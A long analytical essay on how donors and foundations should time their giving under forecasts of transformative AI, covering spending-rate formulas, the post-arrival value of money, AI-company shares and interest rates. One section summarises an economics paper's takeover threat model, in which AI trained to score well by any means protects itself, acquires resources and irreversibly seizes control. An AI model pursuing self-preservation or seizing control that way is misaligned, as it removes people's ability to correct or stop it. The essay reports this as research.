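The same effect appears in a spending plan, and at η = 1 the mathematics is simple. Let *w(t)* = e^(−δt) S(t), the weight of year *t* after allowing for both δ and the chance that the window has closed. It replaces e^(−(δ + h)t) in the earlier derivation, so yearly grants on the best plan are

c(t) = c(0) w(t) e^(rt)

To pay for those grants, the trustees must set aside c(t) e^(−rt) today, which is just c(0) w(t). The amounts set aside for all years must add up to the whole fund. Dividing the first year's spending by the fund therefore gives

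s = 1 / ∫ e^(−δt) S(t) dt

The integral is the expected length of the remaining window, with later years discounted at δ. If trustees expect twenty discounted years, they should spend one twentieth of the fund that year. With a constant hazard, the integral is 1/(δ + h), which gives the earlier rule s = δ + h. The investment return cancels out, as before. If a year passes without arrival, the trustees re-estimate the window and apply the rule to the money they have left.

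A known deadline is the easiest case. Suppose the trustees of the $1 billion fund know that the window will close in exactly five years, make one round of grants at the start of each year, and set δ to zero.

| Year | Fund at start of year | Share granted | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | 20% | $200 million |
| 2 | $840 million | 25% | $210 million |
| 3 | $662 million | 33% | $221 million |
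| 4 | $463 million | 50% | $232 million |
| 5 | $243 million | 100% | $243 million |

The share rises steeply, but yearly grants grow only at the 5% return. A constant hazard of 20% a year also gives an average wait of five years, and the trustees would again start at 20%, but they would stay there.

At η = 1, the first year's spending depends on the mean wait for transformative AI, but the shortcut uses the median. For example, it turns a five-year median into a hazard rate of 14% a year. The mean wait equals the median if the arrival date is fixed, is 1.44 times the median if the hazard rate is constant, and can be many times the median if the hazard rate falls over time.

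### A donor who half believes two forecasts

Suppose the trustees think the hazard is equally likely to be 30% a year, close to Halstead's figure up to 2030, or 2%, close to the expert panel's. They set δ at 1%. A simple but questionable approach is to average the hazards, which gives 16%, and add δ. The trustees would then spend 17% of the fund, or $170 million, in the first year.

They should average the windows instead. If the hazard is 30%, the discounted window is 1/0.31, or 3.2 years. If it is 2%, the window is 1/0.03, or 33.3 years. The average is 18.3 years, so the best spending rate is 1/18.3, or about 5.5%, which is $55 million.

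The average hazard is right for the very near future but becomes too high as time passes, because each year without arrival is evidence for the lower hazard. After five years without arrival, the probability that the hazard is 30% has fallen from one half to about one fifth, the expected window has lengthened to 27 years, and the best spending rate has dropped to about 3.7%. A constant hazard of 16% would give the window a 20% chance of staying open for ten years, whereas the chance under the trustees' beliefs is 43%.

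The long tail matters most because it contains most of the years in which there will be grants to make. Of the 18.3 expected years, 16.7 come from the possibility that the hazard is 2%. If the hazard turns out to be 30%, trustees who planned for the long tail will have spent too slowly. AI will arrive after about three years on average, when they will still have almost the whole billion. But spending too fast is worse. Trustees who spend 17% a year and never change course do as badly, on average over both possibilities, as if they had lost more than 90% of the fund and then followed the best plan.

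Other values of η give different rates. With a 5% return they are:

| | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard known to be 30% | 57% | 31% | 18% |
| Hazard known to be 2% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Hazards averaged to 16% | 29% | 17% | 11% |
| Best rate now | 3.7% | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| Best rate after five years without arrival | 1.5% | 3.7% | 4.4% |

In every column the best rate is much closer to the rate for the 2% hazard. The effect is strongest at η = 0.5, because trustees who don't mind uneven spending will accept very small grants now in return for large ones later. This depends on the investment return. With no return, a dollar does the most good in the early years, when the window is most likely to be open, and trustees with η = 0.5 concentrate their grants there. The best first-year rates are then 17% at η = 0.5, 5.5% at η = 1 and 2.1% at η = 2.

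Other risks limit how much the tail can matter. At η = 1, raising δ from 1% to 3% shortens the average window from 18.3 to 11.5 years and raises the best spending rate to 8.7%.

### After the last published date

Forecasts tend to stop where the tail begins. The latest date Metaculus displays is the upper quartile, October 2036, after which a quarter of the probability remains. The Weibull curve above fits the quartiles almost perfectly, but it leaves practically no chance that general AI is still missing in 2200. In February 2025, however, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) put the chance of a date after 2199 at 1.7%, with an upper quartile in 2038. Survival falling from 25% to 1.7% over the 162 years from 2038 to 2200 means an average hazard of only 1.7% a year.

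The next table gives the best current spending rate, at η = 1 and δ = 1%, under different assumptions about the years after the last published date. The TED-AI column assumes a 50% chance of arrival by January 2028, the middle of the November range.

| Hazard after the last published date | Expert panel | Metaculus, general AI | Halstead, automated coder | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as just before it | 3% | 15% | 22% | 65% |
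| 5% a year | 3% | 12% | 16% | 11% |
| 2% a year | 3% | 8% | 11% | 6% |

The expert panel's rate hardly changes, since its last date is 2099 and δ has removed most of the value of later years. The TED-AI rate varies the most. Half of the probability in that forecast lies after January 2028, so two donors who agree about the next thirteen months but disagree about later years could reasonably spend 65% and 6%. Mowshowitz reaches a similar view without the mathematics. He thinks plans should allow for superintelligence in 2027 but should not fail if it takes longer.

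A deliberate slowdown could lengthen the forecast's tail, but the AI Futures forecasts leave it out. Since August the group has made its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, and the November figures assume no substantial slowdown. Suppose trustees accept a hazard of 64% a year on that condition, but see a 30% chance that governments or companies will slow development enough to reduce the hazard to 5%. The average window is then 0.7/0.65 + 0.3/0.06, or about 6.1 years, and the best spending rate falls from 65% to 16%.

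## Does money stop mattering once transformative AI arrives?

The spending rates above assume that money left over when AI arrives is worth nothing to the donor. If that money can still do some good, arrival destroys only part of its value, so the discount rate should include only the part lost. Let φ (phi) be the good a dollar can do after arrival, as a fraction of the good it does before.

A small donor's grants hardly change the value of the next dollar in their field, so the donor only has to compare a dollar given now with a dollar given later. During a year of waiting, the dollar grows by *r* and loses δ to background risks. There is also a chance *h* that transformative AI arrives and leaves the dollar with only φ of its value. The expected loss from arrival is h(1 − φ), the *effective hazard*, and waiting pays if

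r > δ + h(1 − φ)

The table uses a hazard of 12%, the Metaculus figure for the early 2030s, and a δ of 1%.

| φ | Effective hazard | Return above which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 7% |
| 1 | 0% | 1% |
| 1.5 | −6% | −5% |

If φ is above 1, a dollar does more good after arrival than before, and a higher chance of arrival becomes a reason to wait. φ measures what each dollar can do, so if the donor's investments also jump in price at arrival, that gain counts as part of the investment return.

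Trustees of a large fund also need to know how long money stays useful after arrival, so they can't just put the effective hazard into the spending formula. At η = 1, the best annual spending rate is still one divided by the expected number of useful years, but each year after arrival counts as φ of a year. With φ at zero, the $1 billion fund should spend 13% a year. With φ at 0.5, it should spend 10% if grants remain useful for five years after arrival, but only 1.9% if they remain useful indefinitely, because the trustees can spread the leftover money over a very long time.

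### Extinction or loss of human control

If everyone dies, nobody is left to help and φ is zero. It may also be close to zero if people survive but no longer control what happens. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect some form of AI takeover once machines can do every economically valuable task better than people.

One of their reasons is that firms that keep slow human decision-makers will lose to competitors that don't, so people will hand over control even if they would rather keep it. The other is that companies train AI by rewarding it for scoring well by any means, and an AI with almost any open-ended goal has reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Growiec and Prettner think a takeover would be irreversible because AI's abilities grow so much faster than people's. Extinction might follow at once or years later. In the meantime, a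 charitable fund would be of little use if its trustees could not influence the AI.

A takeover doesn't always mean φ is zero, however. In Growiec and Prettner's best scenario, an AI whose goals match human flourishing runs a fully automated economy for people's benefit. Donors would lose control in that scenario too, but mainly because nobody would need them.

### Abundance

In that scenario the economy grows about as fast as the stock of computers and robots, which Growiec and Prettner put at 20% to 30% a year. At 25%, output is about nine times as large after a decade. If a poor family's income rose ninefold and the value of extra income fell in proportion, a dollar given to that family would do about a ninth as much good as today, so φ would be about 0.11.

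New products could slow this fall by giving richer people more worth buying. According to a comment on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, new goods have historically significantly reduced the tendency of extra consumption to lose value as people get richer, but have not overturned it. So growth probably lowers φ for donors who give people money or goods, provided that those people share in the growth. They might not, since world output could rise ninefold while the owners of data centres receive most of the gain.

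### Seizure and dilution

Savings are useful only if the donor still owns them. A government might nationalise AI companies or tax away the gains, a war over AI might destroy the assets, or whoever controls the most powerful systems might allocate resources regardless of who held shares before. *The future will be weirder than that*, a 2026 post aimed at animal advocates, argues that it is inconsistent to expect AI to replace all labour but leave shareholders' rights intact. It quotes the researcher Jan Kulveit, who mocks this expectation as a more sophisticated version of the hope that one's own labour will always be valuable.

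Redistribution is the least bad of these for a donor. If a government takes a fund and spends the money on the poor, φ is zero for the trustees, but some of the good they wanted still happens.

Even if property is safe, a donor who saves would have to compete with everyone else who has wealth. Few people today spend money to influence how AI turns out, but most owners of wealth will still have it when transformative AI arrives. World wealth is very roughly $500 trillion, so $1 million is two billionths of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that influence over the long-run future is proportional to wealth, and that an altruist gets ten times the usual influence per dollar because few others want to spend on the same things. The million would then secure 20 billionths of the future's value. Suppose also that spending an extra $10 billion on AI safety before arrival would reduce the chance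 of losing that future by one percentage point. Each million would then secure a millionth of the future's value, 50 times as much, which puts φ at 0.02. φ would reach 1 only if that percentage point cost $500 billion.

### Money that still buys something important

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calls the claim that money won't matter "most likely completely incorrect". When AI can do people's work, the owners of data centres and software can get results without hiring anyone, so capital can buy more than it does now. People and firms will also still need prices to decide who gets scarce land, energy and computing power, unless a single system plans the whole economy. However, the essay is mainly about entrenched power and lost opportunities for social change, and capital could become more powerful in general without making a charitable fund more effective than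 it is today.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the fullest case that money would still matter. In its 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that donors should not treat artificial general intelligence as a hard deadline for spending. They argue for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up research, including research on AI itself.

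Their main reason is that organisations today grow slowly because good staff are hard to find and train. A donor who can buy AI labour that fully substitutes for human staff can put a billion dollars to useful work almost at once. MacAskill and Davidson suggest directing this labour to defences against biological attack, information security, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. They also mention neglected subjects that need no laboratory, such as population ethics. They expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. Donors could then spend money to stop superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice from being limited to a small elite.

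Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), an October episode with MacAskill and Mia Taylor, extends the discussion to spending after superintelligence and also covers why wealthy donors should consider handing much of their giving to others. An earlier Forethought paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describes problems that might still need money after superintelligence: AI-enabled autocracies, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings whose welfare matters morally. But it also argues that people can't always leave these problems to future AI systems and should start preparing now, which supports some early spending too.

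### The reply to Forethought

MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5% of their present charitable budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026) puts the figure at 30% to 50% in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply that the funding platform Manifund published in August. Ignoring investment growth, MacAskill's figure comes to about 1.5% a year and hers to between 10% and 20%.

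Carol N objects that by the time MacAskill wants to spend, people will already have lost influence. She thinks that waiting until AI is much better, and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment (making AI's goals compatible with human flourishing), amounts to letting AI take over. She would rather spend while people still hold some power, and use current AI to do it. She also doubts that donors lack things to fund now. She says that US campaigns will spend $20 billion on the 2026 election, and that having wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion could be extremely valuable.

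Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, calling MacAskill's position "bonkers" in a passage that a commenter quotes under Carol N's post. He argues that by the time donors spend their larger fortunes, they will be dead, or humanity will have lost, or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. In the last case, the time when money could have made the most difference will have passed.

According to Carol N, MacAskill and Mowshowitz disagree because MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, and that steering towards the best of them is therefore worth more than preventing extinction. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a typical surviving future is only 10% as good as the best possible one. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then adds 0.1% of the best possible value, while raising the quality of surviving futures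 from 10% to 11% adds 0.8%, eight times as much. If surviving futures are typically 90% as good as the best, the same one-point improvements add similar amounts, 0.9% and 0.8%, and there is much less room to improve quality.

On this view, money can be very valuable after arrival, but only if donors can steer the future better then than they can now. Someone who shares MacAskill's view of the stakes, but thinks that people will settle the important questions before or during arrival, should give early.

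MacAskill and Davidson raise several doubts about their own case. New money might crowd out a donor's contribution, sudden large spending might attract grifters, and a richer world might offer worse opportunities to do good. According to Forethought's summary, MacAskill also worries that the argument fails if people can only learn to give well on a large scale through a sequence of real-world trials, which more AI labour would not shorten. The case for waiting is also much weaker for small donors, according to the episode, because they can still fund some of the best grants available today. A billionaire who tries to give away everything this year will soon be funding much weaker grants, and so has less to lose by waiting.

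### A worked example

The probabilities and values of φ below are illustrative, and nobody has measured either.

| After arrival | Probability | φ | Probability × φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or harmful loss of control | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Abundance removes most of the need | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Seizure or dilution | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Money still buys something important | 30% | 1.5 | 0.45 |
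| Average | | | 0.50 |

If the hazard is 12% and φ averages 0.5, the effective hazard is 6%. Adding a δ of 1% brings the total to 7%, which is more than a 5% return, so a small donor should give now.

Nine tenths of the average φ comes from the last case. If money buys twice as much good in that world as it does today, instead of one and a half times, giving and waiting are almost equally good. If it buys five times as much, the average φ is 1.55 and the effective hazard is about −7%, so the donor should wait even with no investment return.

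The chance of extinction has much less effect. If the donor rules it out and scales up the other probabilities, φ rises only to 0.63, and the total discount of 5.5% is still slightly above the return. Someone who agrees with Mowshowitz might move 20 percentage points of probability from the last case to abundance, which lowers φ to 0.22. Money in the last case would then have to do about six times as much good as it does today to justify waiting. So MacAskill and Mowshowitz could accept the same forecast of AI arrival and still give opposite advice.

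### Why the answer differs by cause

Money for preventing an AI disaster probably has a φ of zero in all four cases, if arrival means that the dangerous system is already running. Growiec and Prettner argue that people must solve alignment before then, on the first critical attempt, because they will not be able to correct the system afterwards. A donor who funds only this work should use the full 12%.

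If "arrival" means an earlier event, such as the first automated AI researcher, the donor could use the months or years that follow to buy AI labour for safety research. Each dollar might then do more for safety than it does today. But the donor would still face a deadline when dangerous systems appear, and should use the hazard rate of that later event to set the spending rate.

People may still need global health aid after transformative AI arrives. If the technology takes five years to change life in the poorest countries, a small donor can still buy malaria nets during those years, and so loses little by having unspent money when it arrives. The risk of waiting comes from more extreme outcomes. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, a post from early 2025, suggests that both extremes favor giving generously to global health soon. If superintelligence goes wonderfully,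 few people will badly need the money in 2040, and if it goes terribly, there may be nobody left to help.

Caleb Maresca replied that the outcomes are not so binary. AI might displace almost all human labour, and a person's wealth afterwards would then depend mostly on how much they had before. In that case, saving now would leave them with more capital. People who had relied on work for their income might need help more than ever, so φ for global health could be above 1.

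For spending on animals, the answer depends on whether farming survives. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that factory farming persists in no plausible future with transformative AI, because such AI could make cultivated meat cheaper than meat from animals and today's agricultural politics would lose its force. If so, money saved for campaigns against factory farms has a φ near zero, and so do campaigners' skills, because AI would campaign better. The post also predicts that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out all life.

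Money for animals in general could keep more of its value. Even an AI that served people perfectly might neglect animals if its owners did, and donors might then pay to protect wild animals or new kinds of beings. Trustees who are free to change causes should compare the best use of a dollar now with the best use after transformative AI arrives, even if they serve different causes.

### Grants whose benefits arrive too late

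The arrival of transformative AI can also cut short the benefits of past grants, such as the later earnings from deworming in OscarD's proposal to GiveWell. This matters more for deciding what to fund than for deciding when to fund it.

Suppose a grant's benefits are spread evenly over 40 years but stop when transformative AI arrives. If the hazard of arrival is a constant 12% per year, the grant's expected benefit is only 21% of the full amount. A grant whose benefits all come within a year keeps 94% of its full benefit in expectation. Saving lives is different, because being alive is still a benefit in a world of abundance. A child saved by a malaria net this year might live to enjoy a much richer world, so only extinction or a comparable disaster would cut that benefit short.

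These losses favour giving early only if the donor expects the hazard to rise. If transformative AI has not arrived in five years and the hazard is still 12%, a 40-year grant made then will also keep 21% of its benefits, so the losses do not change its value relative to the same grant made today. If the hazard has fallen to 2%, the later grant will keep 69%, which is a reason to wait.

*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* models a funder who divides money between fast and slow interventions. In one example, transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2040. The funder spends more on fast interventions in this example than in an otherwise identical one with later dates. The post weakly endorses discounting the benefits of slow interventions to account for AI, and speeding up spending slightly. The only reason it gives for speeding up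 is the chance that new grants will stop being useful, so a funder with a φ near 1 could accept the first recommendation and ignore the second.

*Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* recommends the same shift to advocates who believe they can't predict or influence how AI develops. It favours corporate campaigns for immediate welfare reforms over legislation that might take years to have an effect, and cites the Shrimp Welfare Project, which works with farmers to introduce more humane slaughter. A donor can follow this advice at any spending rate by choosing grants that work quickly and investing the rest of the fund.

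## When do higher investment returns justify waiting?

The trustees of the $1 billion fund earn 5% a year. Many of the donors who worry most about AI work for AI companies and hold shares in them, which have better prospects. If those shares gain 20% a year or more, waiting could multiply what a donor has to give, and the extra money might make up for the risk of giving it too late. A small donor can decide whether to wait by comparing the return with everything that makes a dollar less useful in the meantime. But for a fund large enough to drive down the value of its own grants, a higher return can be a reason to spend faster.

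### The small donor's break-even return

The small donor's condition for waiting depends on two more quantities. The *crowding rate*, *c*, is the yearly rate at which the marginal grant's impact falls, for instance because other donors fund the best projects first. The *jump*, *J*, is the factor by which the price of the donor's assets changes when transformative AI arrives.

Crowding adds *c* to the yearly cost of waiting. At arrival each dollar becomes *J* dollars, so the donor is left with Jφ of its earlier value instead of φ. Waiting therefore pays only if

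r > δ + c + h(1 − Jφ)

Suppose an engineer has $100,000 in shares that grow by 20% a year and don't jump in value when transformative AI arrives (J = 1), with δ at 1% and the hazard at 12%. If crowding is 5% a year and φ is 0.2, the break-even return is 1% + 5% + 9.6%, or 15.6%. The engineer should wait, and can expect to do about 14% more good by waiting three years. If crowding is 15% and φ is zero, the break-even return is 28%, and the same wait reduces the expected good by about 21%.

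| Jφ | No crowding | Crowding of 5% | Crowding of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 18% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 10.6% | 15.6% | 25.6% |
| 1 | 1% | 6% | 16% |
| 2 | −11% | −6% | 4% |

When φ is zero, *J* drops out of the condition. If donations can no longer help a cause once AI arrives, a hundredfold rise in the donor's shares on that day doesn't help it either, because only gains spent before then can.

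This makes it easy to put the wrong return into the formula. Shares might, for example, grow by 8% a year until arrival and then quadruple. With a 12% hazard, their average return is 44% a year, because the 12% chance of a 300% gain adds 36 points. If φ is zero, however, the correct figure is 8%, which is below the break-even return of 13% even with no crowding. A donor who used 44% would wait when the formula favors giving now.

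The condition compares this year with next year, so it can also mislead when the rates are about to change. Suppose new donors are about to enter a field, so that crowding runs at 40% a year for two years and then stops. With a 20% return and a φ of zero, waiting loses 33% a year for those two years and gains 7% a year after that. The donor would then need more than nine years to make up the loss, so the better conditions later don't justify waiting now.

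### A higher return in a large fund

The trustees of a large fund have to use the spending formula. The table gives their best spending rate if the hazard is 10%, δ is 1%, and money is worthless after transformative AI arrives.

| Return | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 11% | 8% |
| 15% | 7% | 11% | 13% |
| 25% | none: postpone forever | 11% | 18% |

A higher investment return lowers the best spending rate only if η is below 1. Each dollar the trustees hold back will buy more later, which is a reason to give less now, but they can also afford larger grants in every year, including this one, which is a reason to give more now. The two effects cancel at η = 1. If η is below 1, the trustees accept uneven spending more readily, so they shift grants to the years when they will have more money. If it is above 1, they want grants spread more evenly, so they spend some of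 the future gains now.

With a higher return, a fund can spend more now and still leave more for later. At η = 2, increasing the return from 5% to 15% raises the first year's grants from $80 million to $130 million, and the fund grows by 2% a year instead of shrinking by 3%.

At η = 0.375, which Open Philanthropy once used for GiveWell's charities, the same rise in investment returns cuts the best spending rate from 21% to about 4%. So a funder of malaria nets who expects high investment returns has a much stronger reason to wait than a funder who thinks returns to grantmaking are logarithmic.

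### Volatile returns

Shares in a single industry can double or halve within a year. If the whole fund is in one asset as volatile as this, the trustees should use Merton's risk-adjusted return in place of *r*:

r − ησ²/2

where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of yearly returns. For a broad stock fund with a σ of 15%, the adjustment at η = 1 is only about one percentage point. For AI shares with an average return of 20% and a σ of 50%, it is much larger. The table again uses a hazard of 10% and a δ of 1%.

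| | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rate if the return is a steady 20% | 2% | 11% | 15.5% |
| Risk-adjusted return | 13.75% | 7.5% | −5% |
| Best rate with volatile shares | 8.25% | 11% | 3% |

Volatility makes savings less attractive, so trustees with η = 0.5 save less. Trustees with η = 2 save more, because the worst outcome for them is a year with almost no money for grants, and they keep a large reserve to guard against it.

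They would do even better if they owned fewer of these shares. In Merton's model, the best fraction of the fund to put in the volatile asset is its extra return over a safe asset, divided by ησ². If safe bonds pay 3% after inflation, that fraction is 68% at η = 1 and 34% at η = 2.

A small donor who cares only about the expected total good done can use the plain average return, as long as the value of a grant doesn't depend on how the shares perform. The value does depend on their performance when other donors own the same shares.

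### Shares in AI companies

In 2025 a group of writers in the AI safety community argued that people who hold shares in frontier AI companies and plan to donate some of them to reduce AI risk should sell and donate most of that portion now. They put the community's wealth at tens of billions of dollars, much of it in Anthropic shares that owners can sell only when the company occasionally arranges a sale. Yearly spending on AI safety was in the hundreds of millions, a few percent of that wealth. They expected far more money to reach the field within one or two years, as employees became able to sell and new billionaires took an interest.

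That is a claim about crowding, *c*. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) reports that by March 2026, 30 to 60 people were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the total would soon pass $1 billion. If a field's spending doubles in two years and η is 1, the next dollar does half as much good at the end of that period as at the start, so *c* is about 35% a year. With a δ of 1%, a hazard of 12% and a φ of zero, the break-even return is 48% a year.

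Shares in a successful AI company might return even more. In the paper's example, Anthropic's valuation rises fivefold again. If this takes three years, the shares return 54% a year and their owners would do better to wait. If it takes four, the return is 40% a year and they would do better to give now. The paper accepts that frontier shares may far outgrow the market but still favours giving early, partly because early grants help organisations grow and so compound as shares do.

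Their case is strongest for politics. They estimated that AI safety advocates were spending about $10 million a year to influence US policy, while people in the AI industry had just announced plans to spend more than $100 million against regulation. Much of the opposing side's wealth is also in technology companies. If the donor's and the opponents' shares both triple, the donor has three times as much money, but winning may cost three times as much.

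The sceptics in the discussion mostly attacked the crowding estimate. One commenter thought that existing funders could already spend ten times as much as they do, but that caution and a shortage of good grantmakers hold them back. Nothing in the next year or two would obviously change that. If this is right, more money in donors' accounts won't mean many more grants, and *c* might be close to zero. The break-even return then falls to 13%, and shares that gain 20% are worth keeping. Another commenter, using invented numbers, put the break-even return at 70% a year, or 40% after allowing for what a donor might learn by waiting.

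So the dispute is more about how quickly philanthropy can absorb the money of AI companies' owners than about how those companies will perform. Hazell's figures support the view that grants are growing fast, but we can't tell from a forecast of more than $1 billion a year how much worse the extra grants will be.

Donors can also get AI returns from publicly traded shares. One commenter calculated that an investor who bought Nvidia in January 2021, doubling the investment with money borrowed at 5.5% interest, would have earned about 120% a year, multiplying their money roughly fortyfold. A similar bet on Google, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC would have returned 64% a year. The commenter admitted to choosing these stocks in hindsight.

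The comment's useful point is that owners of private shares can decide how much to invest in AI separately from when to give. They can sell the private shares and buy public ones, which keeps most of their exposure to AI and lets them give whenever a good grant comes up. If they keep the private shares, they may have a fortune on paper but have funded no grants by the time the window for giving closes.

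The borrowing is harder to defend. An investor who borrows as much as they own loses everything if the price halves before they can reduce the loan. In the example above, borrowing this much at 3% after inflation would raise the average return from 20% to 37% but double σ to 100%. At η = 1, the risk-adjusted return would fall from 7.5% to −13%.

Where sellers in the US put the proceeds can also limit what they fund later. A donor-advised fund, an account for money that the owner will give to charity later, can pay only tax-exempt charities, and these may do only a limited amount of lobbying. Someone who thinks the best opportunities are in politics would lose access to most of them by using such a fund.

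### If the shares crash

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives a reason to take a crash seriously. The five largest US technology companies made $380 billion in capital investments in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. If expected profits don't grow to match, these companies risk bankruptcy.

For a donor, the damage from a crash depends on what each dollar can do afterwards. Suppose AI shares are equally likely to triple or lose 80% of their value over two years, for an average gain of 60%. Suppose also that half of the money in a field is in these shares and half is in cash, that all donors spend in proportion to their wealth, and that η is 1. A dollar given today does one unit of good.

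| | Shares triple | Shares lose 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in the field, relative to today | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Good done by each dollar spent | 0.5 | 1.67 | |
| Good done by $1 kept in shares | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Good done by $1 kept in cash | 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.08 |

The donor should prefer cash, even though the shares have a much higher average return. The shares pay off when everyone in the field is rich and an extra dollar does little good, whereas cash is still available when other donors have run out of money. AI safety groups faced something like this shortage after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a large donor, collapsed in 2022. At η = 0.5, shares are the better choice, doing 1.19 units of good compared with 1.00 for cash.

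But the table leaves out why the shares crashed. If AI progress has stalled, dangerous systems are further away and safety grants are less urgent. If each dollar therefore does half as much good after a crash, the average falls to 0.83 for shares and 0.67 for cash, so shares are the better choice again. If competition has wiped out AI companies' profits while their systems keep improving, the danger is just as near and there is little money to address it. A donor who fears the second kind of crash more than the first has a good reason to sell some shares now, whether or not they give the proceeds away at once.

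### Assets that pay off when AI comes soon

Some donors hold AI shares because they want to have the most money in the futures where AI advances fastest, which is when they expect safety work to matter most. This is called mission hedging.

Holding AI shares to give later works only if the donor has time to spend the gains before the window for useful giving closes. Suppose AI progress over the next three years is equally likely to be fast, in which case AI shares quadruple, or slow, in which case they halve. If progress is slow, the window certainly stays open. If it is fast, there is only a chance *q* that the donor can still sell the shares and spend the money usefully. A dollar kept in shares then does as much good, on average, as 2*q* + 0.25 dollars given today, so waiting is better only if *q* is above 37.5%. If fast progress also makes other donors rich, so that each dollar does half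 as much good in that case, *q* must be above 75%.

To justify waiting, the donor needs a reason to think that money spent late in a fast transition does more than money spent before it. The greater importance of safety in the fast case isn't enough, because a grant made today would matter more in that case too. A better reason might be that the donor could by then fund AI labour that can do safety research. Those who advised selling drew the opposite conclusion from the same link between returns and timelines. They argued that if the shares do extremely well, AI is probably close, and donors will wish they had spent more beforehand.

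Finding the right assets is also hard. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) works out which prices should move if investors come to expect transformative AI. Companies that sell what AI needs and face little competition could make enormous profits until AI-powered rivals catch up. Shares in companies that AI could replace should fall. So should shares in companies whose profits lie far in the future, because interest rates would be high.

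A funder who expects AI to raise interest rates could bet on falling bond prices. If the yield on a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rises by one percentage point, its price falls by 26%. The funder could sell such bonds short, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. This would make a profit as soon as other investors came to expect transformative AI and yields rose, perhaps years before it arrived. The bet depends on whether news about AI does raise interest rates.

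### Interest rates as evidence on timelines

People who expect to be much richer or dead in twenty years have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more interest. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that transformative AI should therefore raise long-term interest rates whether it goes well or badly. Since rates were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within the next thirty to fifty years or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023, new version June 2026) presents their theory more formally.

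A simplified version of the theory is

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance that savings become worthless + γ × growth

where γ (gamma) measures how fast extra income loses value as people get richer. With 1% impatience, 2% growth and a γ of 1, the rate is 3%. If growth were 30%, it would be 31%. Investors who felt certain that such growth would start in ten years would demand about 22% a year on a thirty-year bond.

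Investors are not demanding very high returns on government bonds. On 23 November 2026, inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.58% over five years, 2.78% over ten and 3.19% over thirty, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin said the thirty-year rate, then 2.75%, was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He defined transformative AI as a tenfold increase in economic growth, to about 30% a year, and saw no sign that investors expected it in the next five or ten years, or perhaps even twenty. He thought growth of 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates.

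Investors who think transformative AI is possible but not certain would accept a yield much lower than 22%. If a promised dollar would be worth almost nothing to them after AI arrives, because they would be either dead or very rich, then a constant hazard rate of arrival adds directly to the yield they require. That yield therefore also depends on what the thirty-year yield would be if nobody expected transformative AI.

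| Thirty-year yield without AI | Implied hazard per year | Implied chance of arrival within thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 0.2% | 6% |
| 2.5% | 0.7% | 19% |
| 2.0% | 1.2% | 30% |

All three hazards are below the 1.7% to 2.7% estimated by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and far below Metaculus's 12% to 22%. But nobody knows to within half a percentage point what the yield would be without AI. In November the ten-year real yield rose by a quarter of a percentage point in four trading days, and another report in the same series, *US-Anleihen* (2026), attributes the rise to investors expecting the Federal Reserve to raise rates. Halperin also attributed most of the increase since the pandemic to monetary policy, though he thought borrowing by AI companies to build data centres was probably adding to it. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers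 have debated what AI will do to interest rates.

In the most direct test so far, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) compared US bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, which the simple theory doesn't predict. The average drop was more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks.

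They then divided the dates by whether the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward and did not change significantly around the other 13. The pattern held after controlling for economic surprises and market volatility, but it is somewhat fragile, since leaving out certain pairs or trios of dates makes it statistically insignificant.

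If the simple theory is right, good news about AI made investors expect slower growth, or a lower chance of extinction or abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have lowered the expected yearly chance of such an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 2.9 points, nearly all of today's thirty-year yield. Investors can hardly have thought the yearly chance was that high to begin with, so the simple theory probably isn't the full explanation.

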